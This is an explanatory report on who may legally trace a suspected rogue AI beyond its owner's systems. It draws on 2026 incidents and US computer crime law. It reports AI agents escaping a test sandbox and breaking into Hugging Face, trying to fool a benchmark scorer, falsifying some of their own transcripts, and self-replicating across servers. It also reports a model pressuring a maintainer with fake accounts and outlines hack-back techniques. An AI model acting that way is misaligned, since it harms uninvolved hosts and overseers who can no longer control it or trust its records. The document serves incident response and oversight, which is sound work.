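# Who has legal authority to investigate a suspected rogue AI beyond its owner's systems

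## What does it take to trace an AI outside its owner's systems?

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. The term doesn't imply intent or consciousness, so it covers both a system that breaks into a stranger's server because it misread the limits of a test and one that sets out to escape. When such a system enters other organizations' computers or copies itself onto them, it leaves evidence of what it did on machines its owner has no right to enter. Companies, courts, police forces, regulators and foreign governments each have some power to trace the system there. How far they may go depends on computer crime, wiretap and data protection laws, which legislators wrote with human intruders in mind.

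The owner is the company that developed or runs the AI and holds the rights to its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, so that it can act on computers by itself. The host is the person or organization that controls a computer the AI runs on or has entered, such as a cloud provider or a university. A private responder is a company's security staff, or a firm the company hires, investigating without government powers. Authorization is permission to access a computer, normally given by the host. Whether access violates computer crime law depends on authorization. The main US statute against unauthorized access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

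"Loss of control" is a narrower term than "rogue AI". The 2026 International AI Safety Report reserves it for systems that operate outside anyone's control where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts that definition. The OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026 would not meet it, because OpenAI could shut them down once it noticed them. They were still rogue, and somebody had to trace them. Tracing is part of the detection and verification stages, which Gruetzemacher describes as very challenging and leaves outside the paper's framework. People have to establish that a system is loose, and where it is, before they can contain it.

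### Agents that reach out and copies that leave

An AI can cause trouble on other people's computers while running entirely on its owner's, or it can run somewhere else altogether. The essay *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* similarly distinguishes a model that runs without permission inside the lab's own datacenter, which it treats as an underrated possibility, from a model whose weights are on hardware the lab does not control. Developers plan for the two separately. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" and "persistent rogue internal deployment" as separate pathways to harm. Self-exfiltration means an AI copies its own weights to a computer its owner does not control.

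For an investigator, the difference is mostly in who can shut the AI down and who has the logs. OpenAI had started the July agents itself for a cybersecurity test, and they kept running on its machines while they attacked Hugging Face, so it needed nobody's permission to stop them. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff had shut down the workloads of the model family responsible and locked down its weights by July 23; they found another, little-used version and shut it down on July 29. The company also had its own records of what the agents had done.

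The files the agents left on other companies' systems were harder to deal with. The agents had installed a control script on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands from a public dataset every five seconds, and they had stored credentials and attack files in a customer's account at another company. Stopping the model did not affect these files, which contained part of the evidence.

An AI's owner can't switch off a copy of the weights on someone else's computer. The owner's logs can show the copy leaving, but the host holds any records of what it does afterwards. To stop it, someone must get every host to cooperate, obtain an order against every host, or act without either.

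### Has a frontier model copied itself out?

As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) has copied its own weights out of its owner's control. In July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into outside organizations during security tests. It wrote that Claude did not "exfiltrate itself" or deliberately try to escape its test environment in any of them. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face intrusion describes agents taking credentials, private code and benchmark data, but mentions no export of weights.

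These statements depend on how thorough the searches behind them were. Anthropic based its July disclosure on a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its agents did and wrote. The scan missed a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks. Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. In February and March, METR had examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This finding concerns what agents could do inside a company, and METR did not report that any had done it.

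In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, reported that an agent running on Qwen 3.6, a model whose weights anyone can download, had broken into test servers and installed working copies of itself. The Decoder reported that in one run it went from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, averaging about 50 minutes for each successful hop. Palisade called the prospect of shutting down such an agent a jurisdictional nightmare. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of tests and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but Euronews (2026) noted that these commercial models were installing Qwen's files. The test did not include copying their own weights, which their owners guard, and that step would matter most if a frontier model escaped. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, one outside expert described the result as closer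 to "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help.

The first model to spread outside its owner's systems may be a small one. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study for Anthropic, found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole replication process in simplified tests. Models with 30 billion parameters (the numbers in the weights) or fewer managed many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and to become capable of spreading across cheap household devices soon after. Growth might be slow, with the number of copies doubling over days, but the copies would be running in ordinary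 households, with no central point to shut off. If the weights were already public, the developer would have no record of a theft from which to start a trace.

### A hypothetical escape

Suppose a California company finds that one of its models has copied its weights to a cloud account in Virginia, which someone or something rented with a stolen card. From there, the model hacked a university server in Ohio and copied itself to it, then copied itself to a machine at a hosting company in Germany. The copies take their commands from a public code repository. The company knows these locations, but not whether all three copies still run, what else they have done on those machines, whether there are more of them, or who writes the commands.

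Every link in the chain has a precedent except the first, the escape of a guarded frontier model. Palisade's agent crossed three borders in a test, and three hops would take about two and a half hours at that pace. OpenAI's agents passed their commands through a public page on a platform that thousands of people were using for ordinary work.

An investigator could take the following steps, in rising order of intrusion.

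1. Reading one's own logs. These would show when the weights left, which agent or employee account moved them, and the address in Virginia that received them. If the company keeps transcripts, they may also show the agent's written reasoning. They can be wrong. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who studied the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's premises, wrote in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. In any case the company's logs say nothing about what the copies did after leaving.

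2. Reading public material. The code repository would show the commands, their timing and the account that posted them. If the copies report back there, it might also give the addresses in Ohio and Germany. OpenAI's agents posted details of the machines they had entered to a public dataset, along with credentials and private data belonging to others, so an investigator who downloads everything in such a place may end up holding stolen goods.

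3. Asking a host for its logs. The cloud provider could say when the account opened, how its holder paid, who logged in and which machines it contacted next. The university could say how the intruder got in. OpenAI confirmed its link to the Hugging Face break-in partly by asking: Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files. The step reveals as much as the host has kept and is willing, or allowed, to share.

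4. Scanning. An investigator sends connection requests to the German machine from outside and notes which services answer. This would reveal whether the machine is up and what software it exposes, and perhaps whether a program for running AI models is listening. It would not reveal files. It is the first step in which the investigator probes a machine that belongs to someone else.

5. Logging in with found credentials. The repository may contain the password or key that the AI uses on the Ohio server. With it an investigator could see what is running, whether the weights are there and what the copy has been doing, plus everything else the account can open. OpenAI's agents also got into Hugging Face with credentials they had found lying exposed on the internet. The investigator's motive would be better, but the act at the keyboard would be much the same.

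6. Intercepting traffic. Capturing data as it moves to and from the server would expose commands as they arrive and could lead to copies nobody has found yet. Encryption may hide the contents and leave only the addresses, times and volumes. On a university network the capture could also sweep in messages between people with no connection to the case.

7. Copying data from a host. A full copy of the server's disk and memory would be the best evidence available. It would preserve what the AI did, and the company could compare the weights on the server with its own. A failed match would not settle the matter. In the controlled experiments reported in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent with a routine maintenance task retrained and replaced the model that powered it, although nobody had told it to. A copy that had done the same in Ohio would no longer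 be identical to the original files. The disk would hold the university's data too.

8. Disabling or deleting the AI. This reveals the least. If commands keep appearing in the repository and results keep coming back, other copies exist. Deletion also destroys evidence unless somebody has copied the machine first, and a mistake could take down a service that the university depends on. Yet it is the only step on the list that stops the harm. When OpenAI's staff found an internal server compromised in early July, they took it offline and preserved its storage. They could do both because the server was theirs.

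### Innocent hosts and uncertain attribution

As far as the company can tell, none of the three hosts in the hypothetical has done anything wrong. The cloud provider rented out a machine and received what looked like payment, the university is the victim of a break-in, and the German firm may have no idea what its customer is running. Under the law, the company is generally expected to ask permission, but this is awkward in all three cases. In Virginia, the provider controls the hardware, but the account holder is a fraud and the person named on the card has never heard of the account. The university can let an investigator onto its server, but the students and staff whose records are stored there have their own interests. In Germany, other customers may share the machine, and they are protected by a different country's law. A rule that let AI owners follow their models onto any computer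 would mostly give them access to the computers of people their models had already harmed. But if the next hop is 50 minutes away, the AI may move again before all three hosts reply.

Investigators also have to work out who or what was responsible. If the weights are on a German server, the model may have copied itself there, an outsider may have stolen it and be running it by hand, or an employee may have taken it. The essay on rogue deployments also considers staff who run a model without permission. The commands in the repository could come from a person or from another copy of the model. Early on, the victim may know even less. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous attacker had broken in. The public learned only days later that the attacker was OpenAI's own models (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*).

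The legal powers available depend on whether a person stole the model or it escaped without anyone intending it. A human thief is an ordinary suspect, and police know which court orders to request. If nobody intended the escape, there may be no crime to investigate, or the fault may lie with the company that let the model out. That company has the best logs, the original weights for comparison and the strongest reason to act quickly. But it is also the most likely defendant, and if it searched its victims' servers, it would be handling evidence of its own fault.

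## How were the 2026 AI break-ins traced?

In July 2026, Hugging Face and OpenAI spent days investigating the same break-in without knowing it. Hugging Face had found an intruder on its servers but did not know whose it was, and OpenAI was dealing with agents misbehaving in a test environment, unaware that they had been inside Hugging Face's systems. The companies connected the two incidents on July 20, mostly by reading their own records and asking each other questions. At two points, though, the investigation involved accessing a machine or an account that belonged to somebody else, and it is unclear who gave permission.

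The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that scores models on finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated environments where they could fetch software packages only through an internal server running Artifactory. On July 8 they got through that server to the public internet. The next day they took over a Modal cloud customer's container, a walled-off environment for running one application. They also began storing files in an account at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". From July 11 to July 13 they were inside Hugging Face's systems, where they ran commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents coordinating on an improvised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack.

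By then the evidence was spread across OpenAI's systems, Hugging Face's systems, the Modal customer's container, the Organization 1 account, and public repositories.

### Hugging Face's side

Hugging Face first investigated its own systems, for which it needed nobody's permission. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and started replacing credentials. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an autonomous agent system and more than 17,000 recorded events. The company did not know which model had powered the attack, or whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or one anybody could download. It had also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

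Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on July 27. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The summary covers about 17,600 actions starting on July 9, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company could look back that far because it had obtained some of the agents' own logs from the Modal customer's container, which they were using as a base, and matched them against its platform logs. Hugging Face wrote that it retrieved the agents' logs "during our counter-intervention to stop the intrusion", but it did not explain in that summary who had agreed to this.

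Hugging Face may have had permission to retrieve the logs, since Modal or its customer could have handed them over or let Hugging Face's staff in. That would be much like asking a host for its records. But according to Modal, the customer had built the application to run code submitted by anyone on the internet, with no login, so Hugging Face could also have entered the way the agents did. The agents had also used a stolen key to connect the container to Hugging Face's private network, which makes the situation less clear. If Hugging Face didn't have permission, it copied data from a stranger's machine, though for a very good reason, and whether that was lawful would depend on whether its access counted as authorized.

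It is also unclear whose permission would have been enough. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported that Modal's chief technology officer confirmed an agent had hacked a customer's assets, while the company maintained that its own platform was intact. The customer controlled the application and Modal controlled the infrastructure it ran on, so an investigator who wanted all the evidence might have needed permission from both.

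### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face wrote that reconstructing 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, in a passage excerpted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company therefore first tried frontier models through their developers' paid services. To analyze the attack, it had to send the models real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face said the filters could not distinguish someone responding to an attack from someone carrying one out. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

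Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. The team used it to do in hours what would usually have taken days, and later deciphered most of the material that the agents had encrypted. Because the model ran in-house, the team did not have to send stolen credentials outside the company. Hugging Face did not present the episode as a case against safety filters, and said it was sharing its experience with the providers. It advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.

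An investigator may have every right to read a set of logs and still be unable to analyze them quickly, because an AI vendor's filter blocks the work as a suspected attack. This practical limit on private investigation has little to do with computer crime law. A company without the hardware to run a large model itself would have no way around the filter.

A model's findings are not necessarily reliable. The METR and Redwood Research investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits over six days at OpenAI's offices, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read transcripts and messages. Sol made errors that they did not catch for some time. It was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and they could not rule out that some of its analysis was deliberately false.

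### OpenAI's side, and the match on July 20

OpenAI had better evidence than Hugging Face but took longer to understand it. On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted staff to an agent scanning the internal network. They traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the break-in on July 17, the day after the public disclosure. It was a Hugging Face customer and wanted to know whether the intruder had accessed its data. Neither company yet suspected that OpenAI was the source.

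The monitoring tool raised the key alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, when it detected unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. By then agents were breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff began stopping the test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. Everything up to this point happened on OpenAI's machines, and nothing yet connected it to Hugging Face.

OpenAI's investigators traced the agents' activity outside the company's own systems through Organization 1. They found that agents in an earlier run had sent a secret key from Artifactory to an outside site, and that a file used in the theft was publicly available on Organization 1's storage platform. The file led them to a single user's account, which the agents had used as a staging area. The agents had logged in with that user's credentials, which they had found in a public archive of leaked text. OpenAI found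 no evidence that the agents had affected Organization 1's systems beyond that account.

Because the files were public, OpenAI could read them without asking. It also preserved and removed them through what it calls a "controlled process". Removing a file requires control of the account or the platform, and in describing the response, OpenAI does not say who exercised that control. Organization 1 or its user may have removed the files at OpenAI's request. Alternatively, OpenAI may have used the credentials its agents had found, which would raise the same question of authorization as the container logs.

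The preserved files included credentials for Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. This was when OpenAI realized that the two incidents were one, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

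The match alone proved fairly little. Many people can obtain leaked credentials, and OpenAI's report says the overlap made a common incident "possible". Hugging Face then shared two more details from its own investigation: the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account. The server name is much harder to explain if the incidents were unrelated. No court or agency had ordered the companies to share this information, and both could have withheld it, at least for a while.

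OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were involved. A week later it said that the models had accessed four accounts on four services in all, and that it would notify the owners of those services directly.

### Evidence in public, and evidence by invitation

The agents had left so much material in the open that outsiders could investigate too. The security company HiddenLayer catalogued 544 objects in two public Hugging Face repositories and retrieved 510 of them, including attack tools, stolen files and working credentials. *Dead Drops in Public* (HiddenLayer, 2026) stresses that the company did not log in to or exploit anyone's systems, or run anything it found. HiddenLayer reported the credentials to the affected party and did not publish them. It also distinguished "public" material from "publicly accessible" material, such as Hugging Face's internal configuration, which anyone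 could download from these repositories but which Hugging Face had never meant to publish.

Public evidence was limited. HiddenLayer's files covered eight hours and 36 minutes of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. The same tools were repeatedly rebuilt from scratch, and HiddenLayer could not tell whether one agent with a poor memory or many working at once had built them. The tools also revealed little about who was behind them, because they included both careful encryption and a crude eight-line program for stealing credentials. Hugging Face's guess about the source therefore looks lucky. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that chief executive Clem Delangue later said the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated.

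OpenAI's internal records contained information that HiddenLayer's files did not, but only people OpenAI invited could see them. Under an agreement reached on July 29, OpenAI gave the METR and Redwood investigators about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. The investigators could request more data but could not pull it from OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the main model involved. OpenAI set the dates under review and could redact non-public information, though the investigators reported no important redactions beyond those they marked. They took no payment. Their remit did not include assessing how well OpenAI had run its own investigation.

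Hugging Face concluded from the agents' commands that they had come to steal the test's solutions. METR and Redwood, which could read the agents' written reasoning, judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. An investigator who needs to establish why an AI did something will probably need transcripts of its reasoning, which the owner normally holds.

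OpenAI missed things in its own logs that outsiders found. In September Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two user accounts on Hugging Face and sent oddly formatted files to its servers as early as May 13. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), a republished Reuters story, reports that OpenAI said its August report had already disclosed the May 13 event, while researchers said the probing went beyond what the report described. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers found evidence that the probing was part of the July attack.

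OpenAI's agents had also carried out malicious activity on RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realized this only after the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, had found it. A company can evidently have the logs and still miss such activity if nobody knows what to look for in them.

### What law enforcement did

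Very little is known. Hugging Face had already called the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted it, according to a Reuters report excerpted by skybrian, but Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened an investigation. The FBI declined to comment to Fortune and to Fox Business. The headline of an article in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava, *Már az FBI is nyomoz az AI-ügynök ellenőrizetlen támadása után* (2026), states that the FBI is investigating, but Reuters' more cautious account is safer to rely on.

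As of early December 2026, no public account describes a warrant, a seizure or any other step by the FBI in the case. The bureau may have done a good deal that has not been made public. But the companies made the connection four days after Hugging Face announced its report to law enforcement, and neither credits an agency with helping. The best-documented official demand for evidence came afterwards, when 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*).

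### When the victim has not noticed

Hugging Face raised the alarm about its own break-in. Of the three organizations in Anthropic's July disclosure, two had not noticed that Claude models had broken in, so they had nothing to report to the police and no list of replaced credentials to compare. Whether they found out depended on Anthropic deciding to look and then to tell them.

This limits what a rule based on the host's permission can achieve, because a host that doesn't know about an intrusion can't invite anyone to investigate it. The owner has to contact the host first, which means admitting that its own model was responsible. Anthropic's first search also missed the January break-in, so even an owner that searches may not identify every host it needs to contact.

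In July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The model also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Newstex's *From simulation to reality* ranks the incident among the more alarming cases reported after the Hugging Face story. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no harm resulted. Anthropic's assessment notes that the model had internet access during the test and that its cyber safeguards were off.

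In this case, Anthropic had built the model and a public agency was running it, whereas OpenAI had done both. If the code had caused damage, the maintainer would have had two organizations to ask for evidence, one of them part of a government.

The institute could also rerun the scenario, which METR and Redwood could not do with OpenAI's main model. In the replays, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. These results are useful evidence about whether the model had simply mistaken a real target for a simulated one. A search of the maintainer's computer could not have produced them, because they came from running the model itself.

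### Why the next trace may be harder

OpenAI and Hugging Face were established companies that could find each other and were willing to talk. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Delangue publicly praised OpenAI's collaboration. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face would still have had the name of the Artifactory server in its evidence. That was a good lead, but to follow it, Hugging Face would have had to persuade OpenAI to explain, or get a court or the police to compel it.

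The agents also ran on their owner's machines. The two companies did not have to rush to stop the intrusion at Hugging Face, because it had ended on July 13, a week before they made the connection. METR and Redwood found that activity had dropped partly because many of the agents' test runs had ended.

In the hypothetical escape, the copies are not part of a test run that will end, so they can keep working while the California company looks for the right person to ask.

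## When does a private investigator break computer crime law?

If the California company logs in to the university's server to look for its model, it will probably commit a federal crime. Under the CFAA, it needs the host's permission, and owning the model or having a good reason to look for it doesn't count as permission. Other steps in a trace are lawful. A few, including scanning a stranger's machine and sending a shutdown command to a copy of the model running on it, are legally uncertain because courts have hardly dealt with them.

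An investigator may face more legal risk under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) than the company whose AI broke in. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), the general view is that OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not violate the CFAA in this year's break-ins, partly because the statute requires intentional access and no human decided to break in. A security engineer who uses a found password to log in to someone else's server has decided to break in.

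### Access and permission

The provision an investigator is most likely to violate is § 1030(a)(2). The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030* (2015) covers anyone who deliberately enters a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby gets information from a "protected computer". Protected computers include any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, even one outside the United States, so all three machines in the hypothetical qualify. An investigator can violate the provision without obtaining secret information or causing any harm.

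A first offense carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or obtained information worth more than $5,000. A company that copied back a valuable model might meet both conditions. Attempts are also crimes, so an investigator who tries a password can still be guilty if it fails.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a Georgia police sergeant who had looked up a license plate in a police database for money, although his department allowed him to use the database only for police work. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to get license-plate records from that database, whatever his reason. A person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases.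 The Court called this test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry" and applied the same approach to outsiders who have no permission.

The decision narrowed the CFAA, but it offers little protection to someone tracing a rogue AI. If a bad motive does not make permitted access criminal, good intentions are unlikely to excuse access without permission. John Carlin, a former Justice Department attorney, similarly writes in a 2025 essay for Aspen Digital that the constructive aims of hacking back may be irrelevant under the CFAA.

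In a footnote that Lawfare quotes, the Court left open whether only technological limits count as gates or whether contracts and policies do too. Suppose the terms of service of the public code repository forbid bulk downloading. The company can still download everything without violating the CFAA if only technological limits count, but doing so may violate the law if contracts count too.

For now, the legal risk of reading public material is low. The Department of Justice wrote in *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020) that there is "practically no risk" of federal criminal liability in reading and collecting openly posted messages, even on criminal forums. It also cited *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, sided with a company that had collected data from public web pages. The court reached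 the same result in 2022, after *Van Buren*.

Hugging Face's retrieval of the agents' logs from the Modal customer's container is a harder case. The application required no login, so one could argue that anyone was authorized to access it. But under the department's guidance, only the intended means of access is authorized, and the customer presumably did not intend visitors to read files that other visitors had left behind. If Hugging Face did enter without asking, a court could plausibly decide either way.

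### Owning the weights

Under the reasoning in *Van Buren*, the company's rights in the weights do not entitle it to get them from the university's server. The Supreme Court rejected a similar claim of entitlement in that case, giving the example of an employee who hacks into an electronic personnel file but could have obtained a paper copy from human resources. The right to the paper copy is no excuse, because liability under the CFAA depends on whether the person was entitled to get the information by using that computer. Unlike that employee, the company is not even allowed to use the computer.

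In 2018 guidance, the Department of Justice advised victims of cyber incidents not to access, modify or damage a computer they do not own or operate, even if it appears to have taken part in an attack. Doing so may violate federal law "regardless of the victim's motive". The guidance does not bind courts, but it shows how federal prosecutors view the law. The department recommends telling law enforcement immediately and says a victim may also contact the administrator of the network where its stolen data is stored.

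### Sending a shutdown command

The company might send its model a command to stop without entering the server. That avoids the rule on access but not § 1030(a)(5)(A), which doesn't require access. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage to a protected computer without authorization. The U.S. Code defines damage as any impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, programs, systems or information. The model is a program, and a command that stops it makes it unavailable.

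The company's best argument is that it can authorize damage to its own program, which the university never wanted on its server. This argument has some chance because the provision does not specify whose authorization is necessary. But the provision concerns damage to a protected computer, and the computer belongs to the university. In an essay for Aspen Digital, Carlin reads the provision as a blanket ban on impairing the integrity of data on someone else's machine, including by deleting it. Until a court rules on such a command, the company would be taking a serious risk by issuing one.

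Whether the company breaks the law depends on how it stops the model. If the copies rely on a service that the company runs, it can cut them off by changing its own systems. If anyone may post in the public repository, the company could post a stop command there without logging in to the Ohio server, but the command could still cause "damage" to that server. Logging in to the server and ending the process would probably violate both provisions.

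A posted command would also reach copies that the company doesn't know about, and one of them might be on a hospital's computer. The maximum sentence under § 1030(a)(5)(A) rises to ten years if the damage affects ten or more protected computers within a year, injures someone, causes losses of at least $5,000 or does certain other kinds of harm. A general shutdown command therefore becomes more useful as the model spreads, but its sender also risks a longer sentence.

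A shutdown mechanism built into the model beforehand would be easier to defend. Carlin suggests that if an attacker takes files containing a hidden tool, and the company issues no commands afterwards, the company could deny that it intentionally accessed the attacker's computer or knowingly sent anything to it. This argument would fit a model designed not to run on outside hardware fairly well, though when a model copies itself out, the "attacker" is the company's own system. The argument would not fit a remote shutdown command, because the company would send it after the model had left. Carlin also thinks booby traps that wipe an intruder's computer are likely impermissible.

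A host can sue even if prosecutors do nothing. Under § 1030(g), anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation may sue for compensation and an injunction within two years if the conduct involved one of several listed harms. The easiest to prove is usually a loss of at least $5,000 in a year. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offense and assessing the damage. If the university hired a security firm to find out what the investigator had done, the bill could exceed $5,000 even if the investigator had changed nothing.

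### Necessity and recovery of property

Some practitioners have argued that an emergency could excuse hacking back. *Cyber Security Active Defense* (2014) quotes one who thought that a company that acted on its own would probably not be prosecuted if the circumstances were urgent enough. Another thought that shutting down an attacker's servers might be justified if someone's life were at risk. The first opinion is a prediction about prosecutors, and neither is a court ruling.

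The case law offers little support for a necessity defense. In *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), the Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts may recognize a necessity defense that Congress has not written into a statute. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the Court held that the defense fails if the defendant had a reasonable, legal alternative. The California company has several, since it can call the university, the cloud provider or the FBI. It would have a better case if a copy were about to disable hospital equipment, the company could not reach any of them, and it did no more than stop the copy.

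A defense based on recovering property has a longer history but fits badly. The common law of self-help allows theft victims to take limited, non-violent steps to get their goods back. A footnote in the Aspen Digital essay cites Jeremy and Ariel Rabkin's 2016 suggestion that this doctrine might support a narrower reading of the CFAA or even justify hacking back. But a theft victim no longer has the goods, whereas the company still has its weights and wants to remove the copy from someone else's machine.

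The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law on torts, describes a privilege to enter another person's land to fetch one's goods, unless they ended up there through one's own wrongdoing or negligence. A company that carelessly let its model escape would probably not qualify. Even if it did, the privilege is a defense to a trespass suit, and applying it to a federal computer crime would be a considerable stretch.

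### Which techniques are lawful?

Decoys on the company's own network are lawful under the CFAA. The company could leave fake credentials on its servers, or set up a machine that looks worth attacking, and record any copy of the AI that comes back. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026) write in *Cyber Offense* that, as a rule of thumb, actions inside an organization's own network are generally permissible and those reaching beyond it carry legal risk. Raghavan and Engelking are former federal prosecutors. The three describe a security team that lures fraudsters to a fake website and records the traffic they send, and they rate such defenses as low risk.

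The legality of files that report back after someone takes them is disputed. A company can hide a tracking beacon in a document to learn the reader's network address when the document is opened. Raghavan and colleagues consider this legal on the company's network but warn that it could violate the CFAA if the file keeps reporting from outside. Carlin calls tracking beacons "likely impermissible" but allows that the way they work might support a defense.

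A link that makes the reader's computer contact the company's server is easier to defend than a program that runs on the reader's computer and collects data. With the link, the company only receives a request, so it is harder to argue that the company accessed the other machine. The company could put such a link where the copies would find it, but if a copy opened it on the Ohio server, the company would be collecting information from an innocent university's computer.

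It is unclear whether unauthorized scanning violates the CFAA. Raghavan and colleagues warn that reconnaissance on networks over which the investigator has no authority, including public internet infrastructure, could violate it. But in *Moulton v. VC3* (2000), a federal district court in Georgia found that an unauthorized scan of a company's ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections, did not violate the CFAA because it had not impaired the network. The court was concerned mainly with damage, so the ruling does not settle whether a scan counts as access.

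Under *Van Buren*, an investigator can reasonably argue that checking which services a machine offers is not the same as entering it. That argument would not cover testing a default password or a known flaw.

Logging in with found credentials is unlawful unless the host agrees. The Department of Justice warns that using stolen credentials to enter a forum could violate the CFAA even if criminals run the forum. One case it cites comes from a federal court in Virginia, where the hypothetical cloud account is located. In that case, a husband violated § 1030 by using his wife's password to open her email without her permission.

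An investigator who checks whether a password still works is also logging in. Passing credentials to the affected host, as OpenAI and HiddenLayer did, is legally much safer because the CFAA's ban on trafficking in passwords requires intent to defraud.

Redirecting malicious traffic is lawful as long as the investigator changes only systems it controls. The Department of Justice suggests that victims consider "null routing", or configuring their networks to drop malicious traffic without answering it. A sinkhole sends traffic meant for an attacker's domain to a server run by defenders, who can then see which machines are trying to connect. Raghavan and colleagues count sinkholes among the low-risk defenses.

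To sinkhole a domain it doesn't control, a company needs a court order or the cooperation of whoever does control it. In the hypothetical, the copies get their commands from an ordinary code-hosting platform, so only the platform's operator can cut them off without disrupting its other users. A sinkhole that also sent the infected machines an instruction to delete the model would raise the same legal problem as the shutdown command.

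The company cannot avoid these rules by having an AI agent do the work. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on Perplexity's shopping assistant, an agent that customers had used to buy things on Amazon. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* that the court regarded the agent as a tool and the customer as the one accessing Amazon's computers. The court limited its holding to the facts before it. It left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

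By that logic, a security team that tells an agent to log in to the university's server is accessing the server. A vaguer instruction, such as "find the copies", would make intent harder to prove if the agent broke in without being told to. But a company that had just watched one of its models break into a university could hardly claim it didn't foresee that the agent it sent after that model might do the same.

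### The exception for government agencies

Section 1030(f) of the CFAA exempts "lawfully authorized" investigative, protective and intelligence activity by US intelligence agencies and by federal, state and local law enforcement. The exemption does not cover foreign police, or public bodies that test or regulate AI unless they are also law enforcement or intelligence agencies.

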